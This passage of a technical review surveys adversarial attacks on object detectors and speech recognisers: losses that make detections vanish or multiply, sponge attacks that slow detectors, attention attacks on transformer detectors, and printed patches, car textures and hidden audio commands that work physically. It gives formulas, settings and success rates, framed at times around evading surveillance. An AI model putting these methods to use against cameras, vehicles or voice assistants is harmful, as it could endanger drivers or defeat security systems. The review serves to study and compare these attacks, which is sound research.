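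Choosing which proposals to attack was the difficult part. When Xie, Wang and colleagues used only the roughly 300 that the network normally keeps, the altered image could produce new proposals, which the network might label correctly. They therefore raised the overlap threshold for removing duplicates from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the attack, which left about 3,000 proposals per image. With that many, almost any box the network might propose later lies within a few pixels of one already attacked. Of the 3,000, they kept those that overlapped a real object by more than 0.1 and for which the network scored that object's class above 0.1.

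The attack changes each pixel value by at most half a level out of 255 per step. It needed 41 to 47 steps on average, depending on the network, with a limit of 150. On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, it lowered the mAP of four versions of Faster R-CNN from 59–72% to 2–6%. When Xie, Wang and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, the mAP stayed within half a point of its original value, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes and not their size.

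### Objectness

DAG needs region proposals, which one-stage detectors don't have. Chow and colleagues avoided this restriction with a family of attacks called TOG (targeted objectness gradient), which reuse the losses that detectors minimise in training. TOG runs projected gradient descent on the image, and its four forms differ in which loss they change and whether they raise or lower it.

| Form of TOG | Loss | What the attacker does |
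|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Class, objectness and box position | Raises the loss for the correct detections |
| Vanishing | Objectness | Lowers the loss for an empty list |
| Fabrication | Objectness | Raises the loss for an empty list |
| Mislabelling | All three | Lowers the loss for the same boxes with a new label |

When the target is an empty list of detections, the objectness loss for one box is −ln(1 − p), where p is the detector's predicted probability that the box contains an object. The loss is 2.30 for a box with p = 0.9 and 0.11 for one with p = 0.1. The derivative with respect to the raw score, before its conversion to a probability, is p. A vanishing attack therefore gives the most weight to the most confident boxes. As their scores fall, more of the weight shifts to the other boxes in the cluster, which the attacker needs when dozens of boxes surround one object.

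A fabrication attack uses the same derivative in the opposite direction, to raise scores, but the derivative is tiny when a score starts near zero. The score of a box over empty sky with p = 0.001 barely changes at first, so the first invented objects probably appear where the scores were already fairly high.

A mislabelling attack has to change how the detector labels one object while preserving the rest of its output. Chow and colleagues show a detector reporting a stop sign as an umbrella while still detecting a person or car nearby. TOG's vanishing attack is cruder because it removes every object from the output. Someone monitoring a busy street would notice if all the cars disappeared along with the pedestrian an attacker wanted to hide.

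### Box coordinates and region proposals

A detection can also fail because its box is in the wrong place. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, a box 100 pixels wide no longer matches its object once it shifts sideways by more than 33 pixels, even if its label is right. This would matter for a self-driving car that has to steer around someone, but it wouldn't help a pedestrian avoid a surveillance system, which would still report a person.

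Robust Adversarial Perturbation, or RAP, attacks coordinates and objectness together in the region proposal network of a two-stage detector. Chow and colleagues give its loss as

RAP loss = Σ ( ln(objectness) + squared distance between the box corrections and τ ), summed over the foreground proposals

where τ is a set of large offsets. Lowering the first term makes the network discard the proposal, and lowering the second moves it away from the object if it survives. For the anchor used earlier to explain box regression, 128 pixels wide with its centre at 300, a shift of 0.25 put the box at 332. If the attack raised the shift to 2, the centre would move to 556. The offsets probably have to be large because the second stage adjusts each box again and could correct a small error. It can't recover an object that nobody proposed, however. G-UAP, another attack in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues,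 exploits this with a universal perturbation that makes the proposal network take foreground for background.

UEA targets the features from which the detector makes its proposals. It trains a generator network to produce perturbations that push these features towards random values, mostly where the proposals lie. Once trained, the generator needs no optimisation for a new image. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) collects published results for a Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 67.4% on PASCAL VOC. UEA lowered the mAP to 5.0% in 0.17 seconds per image, RAP to 4.8% in 4 seconds, and DAG to 3.6% in 8 seconds. The attacks differ more clearly in speed than in damage, since the final mAPs are close and the perturbation budgets were different.

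### Non-maximum suppression

An attacker can defeat non-maximum suppression by shrinking the boxes until their overlap falls below its threshold.

Suppose three boxes cover a dog that fills a 100-by-100-pixel square. Their centres lie in a row, 10 pixels apart, and the threshold is 0.45. The attack shrinks the boxes to 20 by 20 pixels and raises their scores without moving their centres.

| Box | Centre | Before: size and score | Before: overlap with A | Before: result | After: size and score | After: largest overlap with a kept box | After: result |
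|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 × 100, 0.90 | – | Kept | 20 × 20, 0.95 | – | Kept |
| B | 60 | 100 × 100, 0.80 | 0.82 | Deleted | 20 × 20, 0.94 | 0.33 (with A) | Kept |
| C | 70 | 100 × 100, 0.70 | 0.67 | Deleted | 20 × 20, 0.93 | 0.33 (with B) | Kept |

Before the attack, the detector finds one dog in the right place. After it, the detector finds three, all incorrect, because a box of 400 square pixels inside a dog that covers 10,000 square pixels has an overlap of only 0.04 with it. The attack has added three false detections and removed the true one, although every box is still labelled "dog".

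Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, turned this into a loss:

Daedalus loss = average over the boxes of (confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

The first term of the loss keeps the boxes above the detector's confidence threshold and the second shrinks them. Wang and colleagues also tried two other losses. One minimises the overlap of every pair of boxes, which for YOLOv3 can mean up to 57 million pairs, and the other shrinks the boxes while spreading them out. They compared the three losses on ten images. The simplest was the fastest, at 22 minutes per image against 40 for the pairwise version, and succeeded most often. When they required the loss to fall by 70%, the simplest version succeeded on seven images and the pairwise version on two.

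At its strongest, Daedalus caused 99.9% of the boxes that YOLOv3 reported to be false. The mAP was between 45% and 59% on unaltered images and fell to zero at all but the weakest attack settings. Daedalus also worked against soft non-maximum suppression, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. This is expected, because boxes that barely overlap lose little of their score.

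Extra boxes also slow a detector down, because non-maximum suppression has to process them. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) used this against YOLO detectors in *Phantom Sponges*. They first tried to slow the network itself by activating more of its neurons, as earlier attacks on language models had done, but most neurons were already active on ordinary images. Non-maximum suppression was a better target because its running time depends on the picture.

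The loss used by Shapira and colleagues has three parts. The first adds up how far each rejected box falls short of the confidence threshold of 0.25, so a box adds nothing to this part once it passes. The second is the average area of the boxes that pass. The third compares the final detections with those on the clean image, and grows when the original objects disappear. They weighted the first and third parts differently because adding phantom objects conflicts with preserving real ones. They trained one universal perturbation on 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others.

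| Setting, driving images | Boxes passed to non-maximum suppression | Time for this step | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Attack that preserves objects | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Attack that only adds boxes | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

Without the preservation term, the attack lowered the detector's speed on video from about 40 frames a second to 16, but the detector would also miss most of the real objects. The version that preserved 77% of them increased total processing time by 45%.

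The worst-case running time is quadratic, not factorial as Shapira and colleagues describe it. If the algorithm deletes no boxes, it compares the first box with n − 1 others, the next with n − 2 and so on, which gives n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For 19,200 boxes that is 184 million, at least 58,000 times as many as for 80 boxes. The step took only 17 times as long, presumably because the hardware makes many comparisons in parallel.

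A later attack called Overload increased the processing time for a single image tenfold, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026). *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that another, SlowTrack, raised the crash rate of vehicles with a camera-based driving system to 95%.

Like DETR, the newest versions of YOLO don't use non-maximum suppression. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) confirmed that perturbations don't slow such detectors, whose running time stayed within 1% of normal. But a driving system usually passes the boxes to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame by comparing every new box with every existing track. Tracking 10 boxes against 10 tracks takes 100 comparisons, and 40 against 40 takes 1,600. The paper's attack therefore raises the number of boxes and spreads them across the image, so that the tracker treats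 them as separate objects.

A universal perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel value made the detector and the ByteTrack tracker together take 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as usual, depending on the detector, but they never missed the 33-millisecond deadline for a frame. At 32/255, a much more visible change, the worst combination took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. Removing non-maximum suppression thus moves the delay to another part of the system, but at the usual budget the attack has so far caused only minor delays.

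### Context

Detectors use information about which objects typically occur together, and Nguyen and colleagues describe several attacks that do too. One of these, CAP, lowers the object scores of the region around an object and raises the background scores, so that the detector loses evidence it would otherwise use to recognise the object.

CAT, the attack with "helper" objects mentioned earlier, starts from a graph of which classes appear together in ordinary images. Suppose an attacker wants the detector to label a car as a boat. A boat is out of place on a street with a bus and a traffic light, so the attacker also relabels some of the neighbouring objects as things found near boats. This can be expressed with TOG's mislabelling loss, using the same formula and a longer list of desired detections. Having to change more labels makes the optimisation harder in one way, but each new label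 makes the others more likely if the detector has learned which objects go together.

ADC and ZQA are the attacks that evade a defender's consistency check, which flags objects that don't fit the scene, such as a boat among buses. Evading the check leaves the attacker fewer labels to choose from, but a plausible error might put a driver in more danger than an implausible one. If the detector labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the label fits the scene and the car might act on it.

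### How the attacks compare under the same limits

Most of these results come from different detectors, images and budgets, but Nguyen and colleagues ran five attack methods on the same Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 models, using the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017. They allowed at most ten queries, each a round in which the attack uses the detector's output to update the perturbation. Attacks on the whole image could change each pixel value by at most 10/255, while the patch attacks, DPatch and DPAttack, had no such limit.

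On clean images, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 58.1% and YOLOv3 had an mAP of 52.8%. These figures appear to use a single overlap threshold of 0.5, although the survey defines mAP as an average over several thresholds. The table gives the drop in mAP as a percentage of the clean value.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, 10 queries | Faster R-CNN, 1 query | YOLOv3, 10 queries | YOLOv3, 1 query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
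| TOG, untargeted | 55.59% | 16.87% | 60.22% | 14.77% |
| TOG, vanishing | 30.80% | 22.89% | 39.20% | 24.43% |
| TOG, fabrication | 14.77% | 11.53% | 27.46% | 13.63% |
| EBAD, same model | 22.37% | 24.26% | 21.97% | 25.75% |
| EBAD, both models | 22.55% | 23.58% | 19.70% | 19.69% |
| CAT, both models | 16.69% | 6.37% | 16.09% | 8.90% |
| DPAttack (patch) | 19.96% | 19.44% | 22.68% | 22.68% |
| DPatch (patch) | 6.37% | 4.82% | 3.97% | 2.65% |

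(EBAD is an attack designed for use with surrogate models. "Both models" means that the attacker computed the perturbation on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together.)

Untargeted TOG did the most damage by far, lowering the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 58.1% to 25.8% in under four seconds per image. On YOLOv3 it took less than a second. A few of the survey's figures are inconsistent, though not by enough to change which attack ranks first. The survey gives YOLOv3's mAP under untargeted TOG as 21.7%, which is a fall of 58.9%, not the 60.22% it lists. The fabrication result on Faster R-CNN and the DPAttack results on YOLOv3 are also inconsistent, by about eight percentage points each.

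DPatch trains a visible patch to disturb both class scores and box positions. It appears to do almost no damage here, but ten queries are at most 1% of the 1,000 to 20,000 iterations it normally needs. After one query, the patch had barely changed from its starting point but had already caused three-quarters of the final damage to Faster R-CNN. Much of that damage may have come from covering part of the picture. The results also depend on the patch's position, since it works better where there are objects.

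Nguyen and colleagues justify the cap by saying that a defender could easily notice thousands of queries. That makes sense if the attacker has to send images to somebody else's system, but a white-box attacker can run the model privately for as long as necessary. Someone who prints a patch and uses it for months has time to run 20,000 iterations. The table therefore shows which attacks work fast, but not whether DPatch is weak. DPAttack's much better result doesn't prove that DPatch is weak either, because DPAttack's patches altered the image about eleven times as much, measured by mean squared pixel change.

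The cap also affects the ranking of the other attacks. After one query, the vanishing form of TOG did more damage than the untargeted form, but after ten it did much less. EBAD became slightly less effective with more queries, apparently because its perturbation shrank from the full 10/255 to about half that. mAP understates the effect of fabrication attacks. If the invented boxes all have lower scores than the real ones, they don't change the average precision, however many there are.

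Ten-step attacks can be far more effective than the table suggests. Yahn and colleagues cite earlier results in which TOG lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC to 2.6%, and their own attack reached a similar figure in ten steps with a budget of 8/255. The number of classes may partly explain the gap, since PASCAL VOC has 20 and COCO has 80. Nguyen and colleagues also had to rewrite TOG for a different software framework, and they warn that their results may differ from the original ones as a result.

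### Transformer detectors and their attention

DETR and its successors lack the steps that DAG and Daedalus target, so these attacks have little to exploit. Newer detectors also lost less accuracy than older ones in the transfer tests of Nguyen and colleagues. However, the attention mechanism that distinguishes DETR and its successors gives attackers a new target.

DETR turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, called tokens. In each layer of its encoder, every token gathers information from the others. The layer computes a raw score z for each token it might draw on and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

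weight of token s = e^(z of s) / Σ e^z, summed over all tokens

The output is the average of the tokens' contents, using these weights. With three tokens and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For a token on an elephant's ear, other parts of the elephant should get the high weights.

The first attacks on attention used patches. Attention-Fool trains a patch so that nearly all tokens assign their highest weight to the token it covers and little to the real objects. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) belongs to the same line of work. Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few points whose positions the network computes, so a single patch can't attract every token. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam and colleagues, 2025) attacks these detectors with two patches. One redirects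 the sampled points to the other, which contains the misleading pattern. The attack reduced average precision on COCO to 0%.

Yahn and colleagues spread a faint perturbation over the whole image. Their attack is called AFOG, for attention-focused offensive gradient, but the "attention" in the name is the attack's own and not the detector's. It is a map A with one value per pixel, which strengthens or weakens the perturbation P there:

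altered image = Π( x + A · P )

In each of ten steps, AFOG updates A and P to make the class labels and box positions wrong. The map A starts at 1 everywhere, and its values usually grow first on the main objects and then around them. Because the loss uses only the detector's output, AFOG also works on detectors without attention.

AFOG lowered the mAP of DETR on COCO from 42.1% to 4.1% with a budget of 8/255. Of the 12 transformer detectors it attacked, DETA was the hardest to fool, falling from 62.9% to 25.6%, but a vanishing version of the attack reduced DETA to 3.7% and left none of the 12 above 5.1%. The map accounted for only part of this, improving the results by 15% on average over the same attack without it. Yahn and colleagues also report an 83% improvement over the next-best attack on a detector with a Swin backbone. The next-best attack was computed on a surrogate model, while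 AFOG had the weights of its target, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method itself.

DETR's own attention lost its structure as AFOG ran. By the eighth step, a token on an elephant no longer attended to the rest of the elephant. When the attack failed, this structure remained. Yahn and colleagues call the loss "catastrophic forgetting", but that term normally describes a network that loses knowledge through further training, and here DETR's weights never changed.

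Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, published in August, made this collapse the goal. They run the detector on the clean image, note which tokens lie inside the detected boxes, and write down a corrupted version of each such token's raw scores. Projected gradient descent then changes the image until the actual scores approach the corrupted ones:

minimise over δ: average of (raw score on x + δ − corrupted score)²

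The loss contains no class labels or boxes. Jayasundara and colleagues tried four kinds of corruption. The table shows each one for the three-token example and gives the mAP of DETR and DINO-Swin-L, a newer detector with deformable attention, after ten steps with a budget of 8/255.

| Corruption | Raw scores 2, 1, 0 become | Weights become | mAP, DETR | mAP, DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 42.1% | 56.8% |
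| Dispersion: all equal | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.97% | 4.73% |
| Re-ranking: order reversed | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.28% | 1.44% |
| Peak suppression: the peak moves to the lowest token | 0, 0, 2 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 2.48% | 1.59% |
| Permutation: random order | for example 1, 0, 2 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 | 2.58% | 9.22% |

Random noise of the same size left DETR's mAP at 39.9%. Attacking only the last of the six encoder layers worked as well as attacking all six, which makes sense because that layer feeds the decoder directly. Using the raw scores in the loss instead of the weights mattered more. When dispersion was applied to the weights, mAP fell only to 7.96%. The derivative of a weight w with respect to its own raw score is w(1 − w), so a weight of 0.01 barely changes when its score does, and with hundreds of tokens most weights are about that small.

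Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that attacking attention works better than attacking the detector's output. The evidence is good for the original DETR, because AFOG's best result there was 4.1%. The evidence is weaker for newer models, because the team compared its attack only with the general version of AFOG. AFOG's vanishing version did more damage than dispersion on all six detectors with deformable attention that both teams tested. For example, the vanishing version left EVA, the largest, at 4.1%, while dispersion left it at 11.6%. However, re-ranking did more damage than the vanishing version on DINO-Swin-L, leaving it at 1.44% compared with 2.4%.

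It is also uncertain whether the attack succeeds by disrupting attention. Perturbing the image changes the contents of the tokens as well as the attention weights, and the changes to the contents could be enough to spoil the detections. One test would be to run the detector on the attacked image with the attention weights from the clean one. If the detector then found the missing objects, the changed weights would be the cause.

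## Attacks that must survive the physical world

An attacker who prints a patch or plays a recording can't control exactly what the model receives. The camera captures the patch at varying distances and angles and in varying light, and the microphone picks up echoes and noise along with the recording. These changes often undo a perturbation computed for a digital file, as happened when Carlini and Wagner played their examples through a loudspeaker. Attackers usually address this by simulating the changes while computing the perturbation.

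### Optimising for many conditions at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this method expectation over transformation. Instead of the loss on a single input, the attacker minimises an average over random conditions:

minimise over δ: average over t of [ loss( f(t(x + δ)), target ) + c · distance( t(x + δ), t(x) ) ]

Here t stands for one set of conditions, such as a rotation of 10 degrees in dim light, and t(x + δ) is the input as the model would receive it. The second term compares the altered and original inputs after the transformation, so it penalises only changes that reach the camera or microphone. (In the version that Nguyen and colleagues print, the t is missing from the loss, which would make the averaging pointless.)

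The attacker cannot average over every possible condition, so each step uses a few drawn at random, computes the gradient under each and averages the results. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel is −3 when the camera is 5 metres away and 4 when it is 10 metres away. The average is 0.5, so the attacker darkens the pixel slightly, even though brightening it would lower the loss at 5 metres. If a second pixel has a derivative of −1 at both distances, the attacker brightens it by twice as much, which lowers the loss at both.

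The transformations need usable derivatives too. Rotation, scaling and changes in brightness have them, because each pixel of the new picture is a weighted sum of old pixels plus a constant. Athalye and colleagues showed that the same holds for a simple rendering of a solid object. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of pixels from the object's texture, the colour pattern on its surface.

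The method was first tested in simulation, on an image classifier. For 1,000 altered photographs, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of random views. For 200 textures on 3D models of things like cars and teddy bears, the figure was 83.4%, and the average colour change was about 100 times as large. An attack that must work under a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger perturbation.

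Then they 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and a baseball "espresso" in 59%. It recognised the turtle correctly in 2% and the baseball in 10%, so an attacker who needed only a wrong label, not a specific one, would have succeeded in 98% and 90% of the photographs.

### Colours a printer can print and a camera can see

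Simulated views don't help if the printer can't reproduce the pattern. In 2019 Thys and colleagues made a printed patch that hides people from a YOLO detector, and they added two terms to the attacker's loss to deal with printing and photography. Nguyen and colleagues give the first, the non-printability score, as

non-printability = Σ over pixels of the distance to the nearest printable colour

Suppose a printer can produce only three shades of grey, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and each pixel adds its distance from the nearest shade to the score. A pixel of 0.45 adds 0.05 and a pixel of 0.7 adds 0.2, so the optimiser tends to move the 0.7 pixel towards a printable shade. This works only if the list of printable colours is right. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, and they included random colour errors among their transformations instead.

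The second term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

total variation = Σ over pixels of √( (difference from the pixel below)² + (difference from the pixel to the right)² )

A pixel that differs by 0.3 from the pixel below it and by 0.4 from the pixel to its right adds 0.5 to the patch's total variation. For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the total is about 14,000 if the pattern is a fine black-and-white checkerboard and about 100 if the left half is black and the right half is white.

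Smooth patterns survive distance better than fine ones. Suppose the pedestrian's patch is printed at 300 by 300 pixels but covers only 50 by 50 in the surveillance camera's picture. Each camera pixel then averages 36 printed ones, so a fine checkerboard turns plain grey while large areas of colour remain visible.

### Echoes, noise and telephone lines

For sound, the most important transformation is the echo. If someone makes a very short click in a room, a microphone records the click and then a series of weaker copies that have bounced off the walls and furniture. This recording is the room impulse response, h. Any other sound s played from the same place reaches the microphone as

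received(n) = Σ h(k) · s(n − k) + noise(n), summed over the delays k

This operation is called convolution. For example, if a room returns one echo, half as loud as the original and two samples later, a sound with the samples 4, 2, 0 and 0 arrives as 4, 2, 2 and 1. Delays in real rooms are much longer. An echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds later, or 160 samples at the usual sampling rate for speech. That is half of a recogniser's 20-millisecond frame, so many echoes spill into later frames and disturb the features there.

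Convolution can also describe how a loudspeaker or microphone weakens some frequencies, but not distortion that creates new ones, such as the squared term that ultrasound attacks rely on. Chen and colleagues add that gradient descent often puts large spikes into a sound, which loudspeakers can't reproduce accurately. In 2021 they knew of no systematic research on how much this harms attacks.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, combined three simulated effects to attack DeepSpeech. They restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, which ordinary loudspeakers and microphones handle well. They also convolved the sound with impulse responses from a collection of 615, recorded in many different places, and added random noise. Much like the printability score, the frequency limit keeps the attacker from relying on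 something the equipment can't produce.

They also tested the attack with each effect left out in turn. No attack worked through the air without the frequency limit or the noise. The attack still worked without the impulse responses, but the perturbation had to be louder than the music it was hidden in. Adding them cut the perturbation's energy by a factor of 22 for one piece of music and 36 for the other.

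On a telephone line, the transformation would have to include packet loss and the codec, which compresses the speech. A codec rounds many of its numbers, and rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to approximate the gradient. Packet loss is easy to simulate, but it is hard to make an attack that still works when packets are missing. If each packet carries 20 milliseconds of sound and the network loses 1% of them at random, a two-second command arrives complete only 37% of the time. An attack on a whole sentence would therefore have to tolerate small gaps.

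In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues knew of no attack that could produce a chosen transcript over the telephone network. *ALIF* (2024), a paper on cheap attacks against commercial speech services, describes a later attack, TAINT, that is more robust because it accounts for the effects of internet telephony. But TAINT estimates gradients from the target system's output, so it would not help the caller, who gets no output from the surveillance system.

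### Speech attacks in real rooms

The table lists the three best-known attacks that hide a command in music and play it through a loudspeaker. It gives the energy of each perturbation as a share of the music's energy.

| Attack | Recogniser | Distance | Perturbation's energy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | 0.5 m, in a meeting room | 5% to 95% | 10 out of 10 playbacks for each of six examples |
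| CommanderSong | Kaldi, fed with recordings from an iPhone | 1.5 m, in a meeting room of 16 by 8 m | 68% to 74% | 60% to 96% |
| Devil's Whisper | Assistants from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and an IBM transcription service | 0.05 to 2 m | 6% to 16% | 38 of 50 commands worked in more than a third of playbacks |

The perfect score in the first row is probably too high. Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions of each example ten times through a loudspeaker and ten times through an FM radio, then picked the faintest version that worked every time. A version that works 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of 20 successes in a row, so about six of 500 such versions would be expected to pass by chance. Versions with a success rate of at least 50% could be fainter, in one case by 6 decibels.

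These playbacks also account for the 18 hours that Abdullah and colleagues list for this attack. Playing every version of one example in a quiet room takes that long, not counting the computation. An attacker who wanted the same assurance would still have to spend that time on playback, preferably in a room like the victim's.

For each of the three target phrases, the attack worked with a fainter perturbation in a pop song with vocals than in a cello suite, probably because singing already contains some of the speech sounds the attacker needs.

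In CommanderSong, Yuan and colleagues first tried to record the noise of a particular loudspeaker and microphone and add it during the optimisation. The resulting songs were likely to work only with that equipment, so the researchers switched to random noise. Songs made this way worked with a portable speaker, a laptop and a broadcasting loudspeaker, but the perturbation grew from at most 4% of the song's energy to about 70%.

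They define success as the share of a command's words that Kaldi gets right, so a success rate of 60% could mean that the whole command worked in most playbacks or in none. The rate also varied with the equipment. For a command to call a number, it was 96% with the portable speaker and 60% with the laptop. They chose not to test different kinds of background noise, arguing that in a loud restaurant a device might not understand a normal command either.

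Yakura and Sakuma point out that they needed a weaker perturbation than CommanderSong did, even though DeepSpeech is a more complex recogniser. But their loudspeaker was a third as far from the microphone as CommanderSong's, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

Devil's Whisper is the only one of the three shown to work on commercial voice assistants. CommanderSong fooled a commercial dictation app, iFLYTEK Input. When Yuan and colleagues played three of its commands to ordinary phones running the app, it recognised "open the door" and "good night" every time but never "airplane mode on". A Devil's Whisper command to an Amazon Echo worked from 2 metres away, the attack's longest range, while a command to Microsoft's Cortana worked only up to 50 centimetres. Abdullah and colleagues estimate that a loudspeaker in an average American room could be up to 20 feet (about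 6 metres) from the device. None of these attacks has worked at even half that distance, so an attacker would have to get a loudspeaker fairly close to the device or use one already there, such as a television.

### Clothes, road signs and a model car

A road sign is flat and rigid, and drivers mostly approach it from the front, so adversarial stickers on it only have to work from a fairly narrow range of views. A patch on clothing also has to work while the fabric creases and stretches as the wearer moves. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, simulated this by bending the patch along a random crease in every step of the optimisation. They also rotated it by up to 20 degrees, scaled it to between 25% and 125% of its original size, skewed it, and varied its brightness and contrast.

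When tested with the patches, four transformer models that classify whether an image shows a person missed between 40% and almost 100% of the people. The most robust model had the same architecture as one that missed 66%, but it was trained on a larger collection of images before being adapted to this task.

These figures don't show that the pedestrian could hide behind such a shirt. The patches covered 30% to 60% of each picture, which was already cropped closely around one object, so some of the errors may have come simply from covering the person. The team pasted the patches into the images digitally, so "realistic" refers to the simulated creases, not to printed cloth. A detector would also consider other boxes around the same person, including some that the patch barely touches.

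A flat patch also stops working when the camera sees it from the side. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (May 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore covered a whole car with a pattern. They computed the pattern in CARLA, a driving simulator, using eight distances from 5 to 40 metres, 36 directions around the car, six camera heights and four kinds of light, which makes 6,912 possible views of the car at each location.

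The pattern also had to fool four detectors at once. Averaging over detectors causes the same problem as averaging over distances, since one model's gradient can cancel another's. On a car these conflicts are often local, so two models' gradients may match on the roof but conflict on the doors. Liu and colleagues divided the texture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and made the gradients in each block perpendicular and equal in length before adding them. The success rate on the four detectors was 77% with these blocks, compared with 63% when the gradients were adjusted over the whole texture at once.

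Two of their other choices are relevant to physical attacks. Removing the total variation term lowered the success rate in the simulator by 13 to 14 percentage points, even though the term restricts which patterns the attacker can use. They also blanked out random parts of the texture during the optimisation to imitate objects that block the view. Without this, the rate fell by 6 to 7 points.

The physical test used a 1:18 scale model car wrapped in printed film. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

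| Detectors attacked | Success in the simulator | Success on the model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to compute the pattern | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Transformer detectors | 80.0% | 70.6% |

In the simulator, all the patterns the team compared worked well from the front, the rear and above. Most earlier ones did much worse from the side at street level, which is how a driver at a junction sees a crossing car. The new pattern's performance dropped less there. Expectation over transformation does not specifically prevent such weak spots, because it minimises the average loss over thousands of views, which a few bad angles hardly change. These weak spots matter a great deal for the pedestrian, since he shows the camera many angles as he walks past. An attacker in his position would do better to minimise the loss at the worst angle, or at least to give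 the bad angles more weight.

### Testing patches without a street

Physical tests are slow and expensive. Their results are also hard to compare, because each team works with different streets, weather and printers. Benchmarks address this second problem in two ways.

APRICOT is a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. Researchers can use it to test detectors on patches that have gone through a real printer and camera, with all the effects that a simulation might leave out. But the patches are fixed, so a new detector may resist them only because they were designed for other detectors, and a new patch might still fool it.

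REAP, by Hingun and colleagues, adds simulated patches to real photographs of road signs, adjusting them for the sign's position and orientation and for the lighting. Researchers can then compute a new patch for each detector and test all the detectors on the same photographs. The benchmark measures how often the attack succeeds and how often the detector misses the sign. However, according to Nguyen and colleagues, REAP's creators didn't check how closely the simulated pictures match photographs of real patches.

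The model car test is one of the few direct comparisons between simulation and reality, and it showed a loss of 9 to 11 percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute most of this loss to differences between the simulator's scenes and the places where they photographed the car. If they are right, the rendering of the pattern contributed less to the loss than the scenes did. The loss could well be different for a real car, which has larger reflections, collects dirt and drives past real traffic. A loss of this size would matter little when ranking attacks that differ by 30 points, but it is too large to choose between two that differ by five.

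### Do pictures travel better than sound?

Chen and colleagues claim that images, unlike sounds, lose very little on the way to the sensor, but they cite no measurements. The claim is reasonable if it refers only to travel through clear air, because light produces no noticeable echoes and a printed surface looks about as bright from 15 metres as from 5.

A patch that covers 50 by 50 pixels at 5 metres covers only about 17 by 17 at 15 metres, or a ninth as many pixels. The energy of a sound from a small loudspeaker in the open also falls to a ninth when the distance triples. Chen and colleagues count distance and angle as "environmental conditions" for images, but they count the weakening of sound with distance as transmission loss. Much of the difference they describe between images and sound comes from this choice of categories.

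The experiments don't settle the matter, because researchers measure the effect of the physical world differently in the two fields. CommanderSong's perturbation had to be many times stronger to work through the air. The pattern on the car was no stronger than before, and its success rate fell by about ten points, but the team had designed it from the start for different distances and angles. A fair comparison would fix the success rate and measure how much stronger the perturbation has to be in the physical world, for both sounds and images.

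Echoes put attacks on speech recognition at a disadvantage. As distance increases, the direct sound gets weaker but the echoes stay about as loud, so turning up the volume doesn't restore the original signal. In attacks on object recognition, printing a larger patch does recover the pixels lost to distance.

Chen and colleagues also observe that researchers test audio attacks in quiet rooms, while they have tested image attacks on the street. The tests of the two meeting-room attacks fit this observation about audio, and Abdullah and colleagues likewise describe commands hidden in clean audio as short-ranged and sensitive to background noise. A room is a sensible place to test an attack on a smart speaker, but such tests reveal little about attacks on a voice assistant in a moving car, where the noise changes constantly. Chen and colleagues doubt that impulse responses recorded in rooms would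 be of much use there.

The contrast overstates how much image attacks have been tested on real streets. The example given, an attack on road signs, shows that street tests are possible, but not that they are common. Athalye and colleagues photographed a turtle and a baseball, and the two newer studies used digital patches and a toy car.

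## Measuring how noticeable and how successful an attack is

To compare attacks, researchers need to measure how much each one changed the input and how well it worked. Speech and vision researchers measure both differently, and some of the most common measures are poor indicators of what a person notices or what an attacker gains.

### The size of a perturbation

Most vision papers use an L-p norm:

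‖δ‖ₚ = ( Σ |δᵢ|^p )^(1/p), summed over all pixel values i

With p = 1, this is the total absolute change, and with p = 2, it is the Euclidean distance from the original. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and L0 is the number of values changed. A perturbation of 3, 0 and −4 has an L0 of 2, an L1 of 7, an L2 of 5 and an L∞ of 4.

Nguyen and colleagues also list two measures from image processing. The first is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

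PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( (highest pixel value)² / mean squared change )

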